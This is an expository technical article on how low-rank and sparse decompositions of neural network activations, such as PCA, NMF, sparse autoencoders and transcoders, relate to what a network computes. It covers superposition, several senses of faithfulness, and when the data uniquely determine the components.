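# When low-rank and sparse decompositions of activations describe what a neural network computes

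## What the decompositions do and what it means for them to be faithful

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer transforms a list of numbers from the layer before it and passes the result on. These intermediate lists are the network's activations. Even a small language model has several hundred such numbers per layer for every fragment of text, and a single entry (a neuron) often responds to several unrelated things, so inspecting entries one at a time explains little. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out how trained networks arrive at their outputs, therefore tend to rewrite each list as a sum of a few patterns that recur across many inputs. They look at the inputs on which a pattern is strong, name it (for example, "text in French"), and describe the network in terms of these patterns.

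In 1991 the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman applied principal component analysis to the hidden states of a small recurrent network to trace how they changed as the network processed a sentence word by word (recounted in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Researchers studying image classifiers later used non-negative matrix factorization. The usual tool for language models is now the sparse autoencoder, which researchers were applying to models with billions of parameters by mid-2024.

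All of these methods return components for any table of numbers, even noise, so finding components is not evidence that the network computes with them. What we can learn from a decomposition depends on what the method optimizes and on what we mean by "faithful", a word people use in several quite different senses.

### Layers and the activation matrix

Most of the evidence concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of $d$ numbers at each token position. This vector is the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it:

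$$h' = h_{\text{in}} + \text{Attn}(h_{\text{in}}), \qquad h_{\text{out}} = h' + \text{MLP}(h').$$

The attention block moves information between positions, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block works on each position separately. If we leave out constant terms, the MLP block computes $\text{MLP}(h) = W_V\,\sigma(W_K h)$, where $W_K$ and $W_V$ are learned matrices and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The entries of $\sigma(W_K h)$ are the activations of the layer's neurons, and the block's output is the sum of the columns of $W_V$, each weighted by one neuron's activation.

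Analysts decompose the residual stream, the neuron activations or the MLP output, and the choice matters. The neuron axes play a distinct part in the computation because $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately. Barez and colleagues note that the axes of the residual stream are not special in this way, because rotating the whole space and adjusting the weights to match leaves the network's function unchanged. Meaningful directions in the residual stream could therefore point anywhere.

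To fit a decomposition, an analyst runs the network on many inputs and stacks the activations into a matrix $A$, with one row per input position and one column per neuron or dimension. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, used five million tokens of Wikipedia text; for GPT-2, a small language model with 768 dimensions, that makes a table of five million rows and 768 columns. Every method below then approximates each row $h$ by a weighted sum of components $f_k$ with coefficients $u_k$:

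$$h \approx \sum_{k=1}^{K} u_k f_k, \qquad \text{or for the whole table} \qquad A \approx UF.$$

The rows of $F$ are the components, which are the same for all inputs. Each row of $U$ holds the coefficients for one input. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) shows that PCA, NMF, sparse autoencoders and K-means clustering all minimize the same squared error $\lVert A - UF\rVert^2$ and differ only in the constraints they put on $U$ and $F$.

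| Method | Components | Coefficients | How many components |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | orthogonal, unit length | any sign | at most $d$ |
| NMF | non-negative | non-negative | at most the shorter side of the table |
| Semi-NMF | any sign | non-negative | fixed in advance, usually far below the number of neurons |
| Sparse autoencoder | any sign, usually unit length | few non-zero per input, computed by an encoder | several times $d$ |
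| Transcoder | directions in the layer's output | few non-zero per input, computed from the layer's input | several times $d$ |

### PCA, NMF and semi-NMF

PCA subtracts the mean activation, then finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to it, and so on. A standard matrix computation, the singular value decomposition, gives all the directions at once. By the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, the first $K$ directions give the smallest squared reconstruction error possible with $K$ directions. Fel and colleagues confirmed the ranking on ResNet50, an image classifier, where the relative reconstruction error was 0.54 for PCA, 0.57 for NMF and 0.66 for K-means.

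PCA's optimality comes with drawbacks. Its components must be orthogonal even when the network's own directions are not. Positive and negative coefficients can cancel, so a PCA reconstruction may contain negative values where ReLU makes them impossible. A pattern that is equally present in every row has no variance. In an example from Fel and colleagues, PCA on the dog class may miss the dog's head if every image shows one, even if the classifier relies heavily on it.

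NMF forbids cancellation. All entries of $U$ and $F$ must be zero or positive, so components can only add up, and they tend to come out as parts. The method goes back to analytical chemistry in the 1990s, and a 1999 paper in *Nature* by Lee and Seung made it famous by factoring photographs of faces into noses, eyes and ears. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics*, repeated the demonstration with 13,232 face images and 49 components, and again got parts of faces. The usual fitting procedure starts from random positive matrices and alternates two updates,

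$$U \leftarrow U \circ \frac{AF^{\top}}{UFF^{\top}}, \qquad F \leftarrow F \circ \frac{U^{\top}A}{U^{\top}UF},$$

with multiplication and division entry by entry. Every factor in the updates is non-negative, so no entry can ever change sign. (Unlike PCA, this is a search that can end in different places, and non-negativity alone does not always make the factors unique.)

Plain NMF needs a non-negative table, and the MLP activations of modern language models have negative entries. Semi-NMF allows negative entries in the components but keeps the coefficients non-negative. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) applies it to neuron activations in three language models, with 100 to 400 components. The procedure also alternates between two updates. With $U$ fixed, the best $F$ is the least-squares solution $F = (U^{\top}U)^{-1}U^{\top}A$;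 with $F$ fixed, a multiplicative update improves $U$ and keeps it non-negative. An added winner-take-all step keeps only the largest few per cent of entries in each component and sets the rest to zero, so that each component involves only a small group of neurons. Multiplying a component by $W_V$ gives the direction that this group writes into the residual stream.

PCA and these uses of NMF and semi-NMF are low-rank, meaning that $K$ is smaller than the number of columns and all reconstructions lie in the same $K$-dimensional subspace (in PCA's case, one through the mean). For every input, the reconstruction omits anything outside that subspace.

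### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse dictionary instead has more components than the space has dimensions, often four to thirty-two times as many, but uses only a few for any one input. Delisle and Tan's dictionaries for GPT-2 hold 3,072 components for 768 dimensions, with 64 active at a time. Each set of 64 spans its own subspace, so the reconstruction can move to a different subspace when the input changes. An analyst who says that a sparse autoencoder "found a few features" in an activation is describing only that activation, and the full description of the layer still has thousands of entries.

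Finding the sparsest set of coefficients for a given activation and a given dictionary is computationally intractable in general. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) puts the classical methods beside the newer ones in one notation: an algorithm such as K-SVD alternates between solving an easier version of this problem for many samples and updating the dictionary. A sparse autoencoder replaces the search with a small trained network, the encoder, which computes the coefficients in one step:

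$$u = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}}h + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad \hat h = \sum_k u_k f_k + b_{\text{out}}.$$

Gradient descent adjusts the encoder and the dictionary together to minimize

$$\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k |u_k|$$

averaged over the activations. The first term rewards a close reconstruction. The second, the $\ell_1$ penalty, rewards small coefficients and drives many of them to exactly zero; $\lambda$ sets the balance. Counting the non-zero coefficients would be a more direct penalty, but its derivative is zero almost everywhere and gives gradient descent nothing to follow. Designers also fix the length of each $f_k$, since otherwise training could halve every coefficient, double every component, and so lower the penalty without making anything sparser.

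The $\ell_1$ penalty grows with the size of each coefficient, so coefficients come out too small even where a component is clearly present. Most later variants try to avoid this shrinkage. A TopK autoencoder keeps the $k$ largest encoder outputs, commonly 32 to 150, and zeroes the rest. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so a complicated input can use more components than a simple one. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each component, and gated autoencoders use separate paths to compute whether a component is active and how strongly.

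A transcoder has the same form with a different target. Its encoder takes the input of an MLP block, and its components must add up to the block's *output*:

$$\lVert h_{\text{out}} - \textstyle\sum_k u_k(h_{\text{in}})\, f_k - b_{\text{out}}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_k |u_k(h_{\text{in}})|.$$

An autoencoder redescribes a vector that the network has already computed. A transcoder is a substitute for the computation in an MLP block, and an analyst can read it as a list of rules, each of which adds a particular vector to the output when a particular pattern is present in the input. In a cross-layer transcoder, one component can contribute to the MLP outputs of several later layers.

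### Superposition

If a layer has 768 dimensions, a dictionary of 3,072 directions needs a justification. The usual one is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. ("Feature" here means a property of the input that the network represents, and confusingly also an entry in a learned dictionary; whether the entries correspond to the properties is the point at issue.) In the toy model that Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, take as their starting point, a hidden vector is a sum

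$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i w_i$$

of $m$ feature directions $w_i$ in $d$ dimensions, each scaled by the value $s_i$ of its feature, with $m > d$. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ mutually orthogonal directions, so some must overlap. Measuring $h$ along one unit-length direction then gives

$$\langle w_i, h\rangle = s_i + \sum_{j\neq i}\langle w_i, w_j\rangle\, s_j,$$

the wanted value plus interference from every other feature present on the same input. If features are rare, most of the $s_j$ are zero at any moment and the interference is usually small.

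Two features on a single axis illustrate the mechanism. Let $h = s_1 - s_2$, where both features are non-negative and rarely active. When only one is active, the sign of $h$ shows which one, and $\text{ReLU}(h)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-h)$ recover both values exactly. The error vanishes as the features become rarer, whereas the best *linear* readout never explains more than half the variance of each. There is a similar gap in higher dimensions. According to Shi and colleagues, a single linear map that recovers every combination of active features needs a width nearly quadratic in the number active at once, while a sparse nonlinear method needs only a width linear in that number, up to a logarithmic factor. If real activations have this structure, PCA is the wrong tool, because it can return at most $d$ orthogonal directions.

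Whether neural networks have superposition is less settled than the popularity of sparse autoencoders might suggest. The main evidence for it is that individual neurons respond to unrelated things, but this would also happen if the features were orthogonal and rotated away from the neuron axes, because each neuron would then respond to several features. Barez and colleagues call superposition a hypothesis and not an established fact for large language models, and add that dictionary methods can return interpretable features even without superposition. The success of a sparse autoencoder, a method motivated by the superposition hypothesis, is therefore weak evidence for that hypothesis.

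### Attribution

An activation can contain components that have nothing to do with the output under study. Researchers use attribution to estimate how much each component contributed to a particular output $y$, such as the model's score for one candidate next word. The standard estimate multiplies the component's coefficient by the slope of the output with respect to that coefficient, $u_k\,\partial y/\partial u_k$, which approximates how much $y$ would fall if the component were absent. Attribution patching instead multiplies the slope by the difference between the activations on an original and an altered prompt, and needs only two forward passes and one backward pass to score every part of the network. Both estimates treat the network as linear near the current activation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) recommends treating large scores as a shortlist for experiments, since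 attention patterns and normalization can shift when an activation is actually changed. Some researchers factor tables of attributions instead of tables of activations.

### Four claims of rising strength

People call a decomposition faithful when they mean any of the following.

1. The reconstruction is close to the activation.
2. The network behaves the same when the reconstruction replaces the activation. This is behavioural faithfulness.
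3. Changing a component changes the output in the way the explanation predicts.
4. The components and their interactions match the intermediate steps that the network itself carries out. This is mechanistic faithfulness.

(Shi and colleagues use a finer scale of six levels, running from the presence of a feature in the activations to an explanation of the computation.)

The standard measure of closeness is explained variance,

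$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the mean activation. The output of the network does not appear anywhere in this formula. A two-dimensional example shows how much can go wrong as a result. Let

$$h = (10z_1,\ z_2), \qquad y = z_2,$$

with $z_1$ and $z_2$ independent, each with mean zero and variance one. The first coordinate has variance 100 and the second has variance 1. The first principal component is therefore the first axis, and it holds $100/101$, or 99%, of the variance. Keep only that component and the reconstruction is $\hat h = (10z_1, 0)$. The output is now zero on every input. A decomposition that explains 99% of the activation has lost all of what the network computes from it. Keep only the other component, with its 1%, and the output is exactly right.

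The 99% depends on the scale of the coordinates, which is arbitrary because the next layer's weights can undo a change of scale. If the second coordinate is stored as $100z_2$ and the next layer divides it by 100, the network computes the same function as before, but the second axis now holds 99% of the variance and PCA keeps what matters.

Sparse decompositions can have the same problem. Suppose a dictionary has four components, pointing in both directions along the two axes, and each input can use only one. The best reconstruction keeps whichever coordinate is larger in absolute value. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are normally distributed, this is the first coordinate for about 94% of inputs, and the output for those inputs drops to zero. The reconstruction still explains more than 99% of the variance.

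Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, summarizes this as importance = variance × sensitivity, where sensitivity is how strongly the output reacts to a direction. In the example, the first axis has importance 100 × 0 and the second 1 × 1. Salfati also projected the activations of GPT-2's middle blocks onto their leading principal components and measured perplexity, a measure of next-word prediction error. The intact model's perplexity was 47. It rose to 3,441 with eight components (about 95% of the variance), 524 with 64 (about 99%) and 145 with 256 (about 99.9%). The test set was small, but the gaps are too large for that to matter much. The explanation is less certain than the result, because Salfati found sensitivity to be roughly equal in all 768 directions. By the formula alone, importance would then be as concentrated as variance, and dropping the low-variance directions would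 be safe.

Delisle and Tan found that the first principal component alone accounts for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models (97% in GPT-2). The cause is massive activations, which are extreme values in a few dimensions at a few token positions. A direction like that can account for most of the variance while contributing little to what distinguishes one ordinary word from another. If $w_1$ is the first component's share of the variance, and the reconstruction gets that component almost exactly right, then the unexplained share of the remaining variance is about $1/(1-w_1)$ times the unexplained share of the total variance, which is what researchers usually report. This factor is 101 in the two-dimensional example. It was about 890 for Qwen-2.5-7B, where sparse autoencoders that explained 99.96% of the total variance left 33% of the variance outside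 the first component unexplained. Discarding the first token of each text reduces the first component's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but leaves it at 99.7% in Qwen.

Unlike the dominant direction in the example, the one in a language model affects what the model computes. Massive activations steer attention, and removing the weights that generate them can wreck the model. Even so, a high explained variance may show little more than that the decomposition captures this one direction.

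One response is to use the network's output when choosing the decomposition. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) modifies PCA to find the subspace most relevant to the prediction, so it can leave out high-variance directions that don't affect the prediction. *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) selects directions by their effect on later layers. Across five training runs, it reports around 14 apparently irrelevant directions in the PCA basis of a middle layer and three in the local interaction basis.

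The more common response is to test behaviour directly: put $\hat h$ in place of $h$, run the rest of the network, and compare the outputs. Researchers often report the loss recovered,

$$\frac{L_{\text{reconstructed}} - L_{\text{ablated}}}{L_{\text{original}} - L_{\text{ablated}}},$$

where $L$ is the prediction error and the ablated network has the activation replaced by zeros, by its mean or by noise. A value of 1 means that the substitution costs nothing. In the two-dimensional example, the first principal component scores 0 and the second scores 1.

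As that pair of scores suggests, close reconstruction is neither necessary nor sufficient for preserving behaviour. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports an example from real models, in which a pruned set of the network's own neurons, after a small linear correction, preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did but reconstructed the MLP output substantially worse. The four claims are increasingly informative about the computation, but a later claim need not imply the earlier ones, so researchers have to test each separately.

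*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that a test of preserved behaviour cannot distinguish between two mechanisms that always give the same output, even if the readable parts of the substitute correspond to nothing in the original. Interventions are a stricter test. Ablation sets $u_k$ to zero, while steering adds a multiple of $f_k$ to the activation. A component is necessary for a behaviour if ablating it removes the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when everything else is ablated. Its effect is specific if other behaviours stay the same. Both ablation and steering can produce activations that never occur in normal use, which makes surprising results hard to interpret.

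More than one decomposition can predict the effects of interventions perfectly. In the two-dimensional example, we can write the activation using the diagonal components $f_1 = (1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $f_2 = (1,-1)/\sqrt2$, with coefficients $u_1$ and $u_2$. The reconstruction is exact, behaviour is unchanged, and $y = (u_1 - u_2)/\sqrt2$ gives the exact effect of any change to $u_1$ or $u_2$. But this account describes the network as subtracting two large quantities that both contain the irrelevant $z_1$, when the network only passes on one coordinate. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) distinguishes failures of faithfulness from failures of simplicity. The diagonal account is arguably a failure of simplicity, since it is clumsy but leads to no false predictions.

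In Olah's example, a transcoder produces the correct output for one input through a computation that the network does not perform. The network computes the absolute value of each input coordinate using two neurons per coordinate, $|x_i| = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$. A transcoder trained on its inputs and outputs normally learns those same units. Olah then made one input, $p = (1,1,1,0,0,\dots)$, recur in 5% of the training data, and the transcoder developed a component that detects $p$ as a whole and outputs $p$ as a whole. This gives the correct output with a smaller sparsity penalty, because one component is active instead of three. But the network has no unit for $p$. Near $p$, the transcoder's first output depends on the second and third input coordinates, which do not affect the first output in the network.

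Olah thinks this danger is peculiar to modelling computation. He argues that an autoencoder's components are just a basis for describing what the activations contain, so a poor basis may be unhelpful but will not mislead. That seems right as long as the components are only used to describe contents, but they can still mislead an analyst about what the network uses. The 99% component, for example, is present in the activation, but the output does not depend on it. Olah also thinks there is a limit to how far a transcoder can stray from the network's computation, because it has to match the true result after every layer. Similarly, a program that had to match a sorting algorithm's memory after each step would probably have to be the same algorithm. His note is explicitly preliminary, and the memorized point shows that a transcoder can still get the mechanism wrong within one layer.

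## When the data determine the components

Anyone who has one exact factorization of a table of activations can make others from it. Put an invertible $K\times K$ matrix $Q$ and its inverse between the two factors,

$$A = UF = (UQ)(Q^{-1}F),$$

and the rows of $Q^{-1}F$ are new components that reproduce the data just as well. Reconstruction error cannot choose among them, so uniqueness has to come from the constraints: orthogonality, non-negativity or sparsity. Components are identifiable if the constraints rule out every $Q$ except those that merely reorder or rescale the components.

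Fu and colleagues give an example from text analysis, where the components are topics. On 1,683 news articles from the late 1990s, a classic method with no known uniqueness guarantee spread words about the Lewinsky scandal over several of its five topics and merged a strike at General Motors with a school shooting in Arkansas. A method with such a guarantee returned five topics, each about a single story. A reader unfamiliar with the news of 1998 might have found the merged topics plausible.

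### PCA

The principal components are the eigenvectors of the activations' covariance matrix, meaning the directions that this matrix only stretches, and the stretch factors are the variances. If two components have equal variance, every direction in the plane they span has that same variance, and any perpendicular pair in the plane is as good as any other. Near-equality causes trouble too. Compare

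$$\begin{pmatrix}1.01 & 0\\ 0 & 0.99\end{pmatrix} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.01\\ 0.01 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both covariance matrices have component variances of 1.01 and 0.99. The components of the first lie along the axes and those of the second along the diagonals, so changing each entry by 0.01 turns the components by 45 degrees. A slightly different sample of text could easily produce a change of that size. The directions of the components within the plane may therefore be arbitrary even when the plane is stable.

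Low reconstruction error alone does not determine the components. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* that a linear autoencoder trained to minimize squared error finds the same subspace as PCA but determines the components within it only up to an invertible matrix. PCA determines them by also requiring that they be orthogonal and ordered by variance.

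When the components' variances clearly differ, PCA has a unique solution up to sign, but its components can still differ from the directions the network uses. Suppose a network writes two independent features, each with variance 1, along $w_1 = (1,0)$ and $w_2 = (1,1)/\sqrt2$, which are 45 degrees apart. The first principal component points halfway between them, at 22.5 degrees, with variance 1.71. The second is perpendicular to the first, with variance 0.29. The network uses neither direction, and more data will not correct this. If the second feature varies more in another collection of texts, the first component moves towards $w_2$, even though the network has not changed. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) found in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that principal components fitted to different text collections seldom matched.

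### NMF

The smallest table that shows the ambiguity of NMF has two rows, $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$. (Its columns are the same two vectors.) It has two easy non-negative factorizations:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

In the first decomposition, the components are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and each input mixes them, in proportions 2:1 and 1:2. In the second, the components are the data points themselves, and each input contains just one of them. Both fit the data exactly, as do infinitely many solutions in between, such as $(3,1)$ and $(1,3)$. If the two columns are neurons, the first decomposition has two single-neuron patterns that always occur together, while the second has two patterns that share both neurons and never occur together. An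 analyst would therefore describe the layer quite differently depending on which decomposition they used.

Non-negative combinations of two components fill the wedge between them, so the components can be the edges of any wedge that contains all the data and stays inside the positive quadrant. With more components, the wedge becomes a cone. The components are unique only if there is no slack between the data and the edges of the positive region, or if there is some reason to prefer one enclosing cone to another. For instance, if we add the rows $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ to the table, the slack disappears and only the axes fit.

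One reason to prefer a particular cone is separability, the assumption that each component occurs alone in at least one input. The rows for those inputs are then the components, up to scale. To find them, the analyst can rescale every row to sum to one, which makes these pure rows the corners of the data cloud, the points that no weighted average of the other rows can reproduce. Remote sensing researchers used this method early on because some pixels of a satellite image show a single material. In the two-row table, separability selects $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$. Ordinary NMF, which requires only small error and non-negative factors, still could not choose between these rows and the axes, since both fit equally well. Fu and colleagues stress that the same data can be identifiable under one fitting criterion and not under another.

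Pure inputs are a lot to expect from a language model, in which nearly every token has many properties at once. A weaker condition asks that the coefficient vectors be "sufficiently scattered". The cone they generate must contain the round cone

$$\Big\{x : \sum_k x_k \ge \sqrt{K-1}\,\lVert x\rVert\Big\},$$

and a technical clause excludes borderline cases. With three components, the round cone touches each face of the positive region, so for each component some inputs must lack it entirely. Six inputs with coefficients 3, 1 and 0 in every possible order satisfy the condition, though none of them is pure. Methods that look for the tightest enclosing cone can then recover the components. (With two components, the round cone is the whole quadrant and the condition reduces to separability.)

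Both conditions concern the true coefficients, which the analyst is trying to find. Fu and colleagues say that conditions on the data table would be much more appealing but are generally very hard to obtain. A good fit with tidy components therefore does not show that the two conditions hold.

Semi-NMF allows even more solutions than NMF because its components may have negative entries. The cone need not stay inside the positive region, so $(3,-1)$ and $(-1,3)$ also reproduce the two-row table exactly. Separability still helps because it restricts only the coefficients. Shafran and colleagues use a winner-take-all step that favours components with few neurons. This narrows the choice of solutions, but whether only one remains depends on the data.

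### Sparse codes when the dictionary is known

With more components than dimensions, even a fixed dictionary can describe one activation in several ways. Given the components $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$, the activation $(1,1)$ is either the first two together or the third alone. Classical theory has an exact condition for when this cannot happen. Let the columns of $D$ be the components, so that $h = Du$, and call a code $u$ $m$-sparse if at most $m$ of its coefficients are non-zero. The spark of $D$, which *Can we allow linear dependencies in the dictionary* (2013) uses to state the condition, is the smallest number of columns that are linearly dependent. Every $m$-sparse code is unique if

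$$\text{spark}(D) > 2m.$$

If two $m$-sparse codes $u$ and $u'$ satisfy $Du = Du'$, then $D(u-u') = 0$, and $u-u'$ has at most $2m$ non-zero entries. Unless $u = u'$, some set of at most $2m$ columns of $D$ is linearly dependent, which contradicts the condition. Conversely, if some $2m$ columns are dependent, moving half of the terms in that dependence to the other side of the equation gives two different $m$-sparse codes for the same activation.

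In $d$ dimensions, any $d+1$ vectors are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most $d+1$. For GPT-2's 768 dimensions, this allows at most 384 active components. Randomly drawn directions reach the maximum spark with probability one, so a dictionary with 64 active components would seem to be well below this limit.

*On the stable recovery of the sparsest overcomplete representations* (2010) proves that all codes in the unique range, those with fewer than $\text{spark}(D)/2$ non-zero entries, are in principle also stable under noise. In practice, this range is hard to determine because computing the spark is NP-hard. An easier test uses the coherence $\mu$, the largest absolute cosine between two components, and guarantees uniqueness for codes with fewer than $(1+1/\mu)/2$ active components. By the Welch bound, 3,072 directions in 768 dimensions have a coherence of at least about 0.031, so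 the test guarantees uniqueness only up to 16 active components for any dictionary of that size. Delisle and Tan's dictionaries for GPT-2 use 64, so this test cannot show that their codes are unique, although they may well be.

### Recovering the dictionary as well

Interpretability researchers do not know the dictionary in advance. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) treats learning it as a harder problem than finding codes. A large spark is no longer enough to determine the components, because the inputs must also combine them in sufficiently varied ways. Suppose every input in the data uses the same two components. The activations then lie in one plane and can be written as combinations of any two independent directions in that plane, however large the spark of the true dictionary. Wang and colleagues overlook this when they derive exact recovery for their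 ordered autoencoders from the spark condition alone.

Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, make this precise. For $K$ components with $m$ active at a time,

$$N = K(m-1)\binom{K}{m} + K$$

suitably chosen samples are enough to determine the dictionary, with an error proportional to the noise. That is 96 samples for six components with two active. For 3,072 components with 64 active it is more than $10^{130}$. The number is sufficient and probably far from necessary, but it does mean that nobody can invoke this guarantee for a dictionary trained on five million tokens.

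The theorem also applies when the analyst fits too many components. If each true component occurs in $r$ different combinations and the fitted dictionary has $e$ surplus components, at least $K-(r-1)e$ of the true ones are recoverable, as long as $e$ is not too large. With $r=2$ and ten surplus components, at most ten true components can be unrecoverable. When each component occurs in hundreds of combinations, a few surplus components can reduce the guaranteed number to zero.

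Data can determine the dictionary without determining the codes. Garfinkle and Hillar's example has five perpendicular components $e_1,\dots,e_5$ and a sixth, $v = e_1+e_3+e_5$. If we arrange the six in a circle and only neighbours occur together, enough data determine all six. Yet $v - e_1 = e_3 + e_5$, so one activation has two different codes with two components each. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* proves a related result for autoencoders. There is a dictionary for which every accurate continuous encoder has an equally accurate alternative that activates different components on some inputs. This does not show that trained dictionaries have this property, but it does mean that two analysts could agree on the whole dictionary and still disagree about which components are present in a given sentence.

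### How sparse autoencoders differ

A sparse autoencoder does not always find the best sparse code, because its encoder works in one pass. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three feature directions 120 degrees apart in a plane and feature values of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The encoder that is optimal in the paper's setting returns 0.3, 0 and 0. Part of this loss is unavoidable, because the three directions add up to zero and 0.3 of each feature cancels out in the activation. But a search over non-negative codes would find 0.4, 0.2 and 0, which reproduces the activation exactly and includes the second feature that the encoder misses.

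The coefficients are also usually non-negative, so the dictionary needs two nearly opposite components to represent a property that varies in both directions. Trained dictionaries often contain such pairs. An exactly opposite pair has spark 2, so the classical condition fails even for $m=1$. Non-negativity partly compensates, because a positive multiple of one component is never a positive multiple of its opposite. But when both are active, adding the same amount to both coefficients leaves the activation unchanged.

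The largest departure comes from the $\ell_1$ penalty on the sum of the coefficients. Suppose a general feature $p$ ("dog") sometimes occurs alone, while a specific feature $c$ ("Labrador") occurs only with $p$. If $p$ and $c$ are perpendicular and have length one, a dictionary of $p$ and $c$ reconstructs the activations $p$ and $p+c$ with coefficient sums of 1 and 2. A dictionary of $p$ and $(p+c)/\sqrt2$ reconstructs them equally well with sums of 1 and $\sqrt2$. The penalty therefore favours the second dictionary, whose elements represent "dog but not Labrador" and "Labrador", over the features that generated the data. Training to a perfect optimum would not recover those features, because they do not minimise the loss.

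*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) proves the general rule that in an optimal dictionary, no component is active only when another is. This accounts for feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces a broad component of a smaller one (for base64-encoded text, say) with separate components for its digits and letters. In the limit of a very wide dictionary, every ray of data gets its own component. The analysis assumes ideal codes rather than those of a one-pass encoder, but assumes nothing about how the data arose. The absence of a general component from a large dictionary is therefore poor evidence that the network has no general concept.

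### Negative and positive theorems

A hard limit on the number of active components avoids this particular bias but leaves other freedom. Suppose the true features are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, both non-negative, and the fitted dictionary has three components,

$$\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,1), \qquad \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,-1), \qquad \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(-1,1).$$

Measure the activation along each and set negative results to zero. Adding up the components with these coefficients returns every activation exactly, and never uses more than two of them. A TopK autoencoder with $k=2$ has no reason to prefer the truth. (An $\ell_1$ penalty would prefer it if the features mostly occurred alone, since each would then cost 1 instead of 1.41.)

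In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) show that this is a general problem for sparse autoencoders, transcoders and crosscoders (dictionaries shared between several layers or models). They assume that activations are sparse sums of feature directions, and that each of $n$ features is active on at most a fraction $1/n$ of inputs. The training loss is then close to a sum of the losses on each feature alone, which is zero whenever the dictionary reproduces every isolated feature. If there are more components than features, many dictionaries do this, and some of them contain no true feature.

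They also prove that training can stall. In their smallest case, which has two features and two components, one component responds to both features and outputs their average, while the other never activates. All the gradients are zero, and as long as the same features activate the same components, changing only the encoder or only the decoder doesn't reduce the error. Such a stationary point exists for every grouping of features that an encoder can produce, provided at least one group contains two or more features. Training might still escape by changing the encoder and decoder together, so the theorem doesn't show that training usually stops at these points.

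Cui and colleagues study an autoencoder that uses the same weights for encoding and decoding and has no penalty. They show that the optimal autoencoder recovers the features exactly if no two feature directions have a positive overlap, in the limit where features are so rare that practically every input contains at most one. This optimum is unique when there are as many components as features. Both assumptions are strong, and neither fits language models. The dictionaries in use have dozens of components active at once. At most $2d$ directions in $d$ dimensions can have pairwise non-positive overlaps, so the result cannot apply to a true dictionary with four times as many features as dimensions.

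*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* allows many active components and positive overlaps. Its theorem concerns two autoencoders that both reconstruct nearly every activation to within a small error. The components used by any two observed inputs, taken together, must be close to orthogonal. Each component must sometimes be the only one that two inputs share, no two components may always occur together, and the coefficients must vary enough. Under these assumptions, the two autoencoders have nearly the same dictionary and codes, up to order and sign, and the difference vanishes as the reconstruction error goes to zero. In practice, the error does not get close to zero. It stayed between 0.15 and 0.18 on activations of length one from Pythia-160M, a small language model. The theorem also establishes only that two fits agree, which is necessary for finding the network's features but does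 not guarantee it.

The most ambitious positive results come from Peng and colleagues. They assume a true dictionary with at most $m$ features active at a time, and with directions distinct enough for sparse codes to be recoverable. They also assume that every combination of $m$ features occurs somewhere among the possible inputs, with varied strengths. In their first theorem, they prove that no other such dictionary can describe all inputs exactly with fewer active components, and that any smaller dictionary must use at least twice as many on some input. Their second theorem is closer to practice because it covers dictionaries that are too small and reconstructions that are imperfect. Under this theorem, a feature is recoverable if it occurs often enough compared with the combined frequency of all the features that do not fit in the dictionary. Larger dictionaries should therefore keep the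 common features and add rarer ones.

The number of features the theorem covers depends on how quickly their frequencies fall. If the $i$-th most common feature has frequency proportional to $1/i^2$, that number is proportional to the square root of the dictionary's size, or about 360 times an unknown constant for a dictionary of size 131,072. In simulations many more features were recoverable, so the bound is probably loose. The theorem's assumptions are harder to judge. They are that no feature always accompanies another, that the number of active features is constant, that the analyst has chosen that number correctly, and that training comes within a constant factor of the best possible loss. Tang and colleagues' stationary points are a reason to doubt the last assumption.

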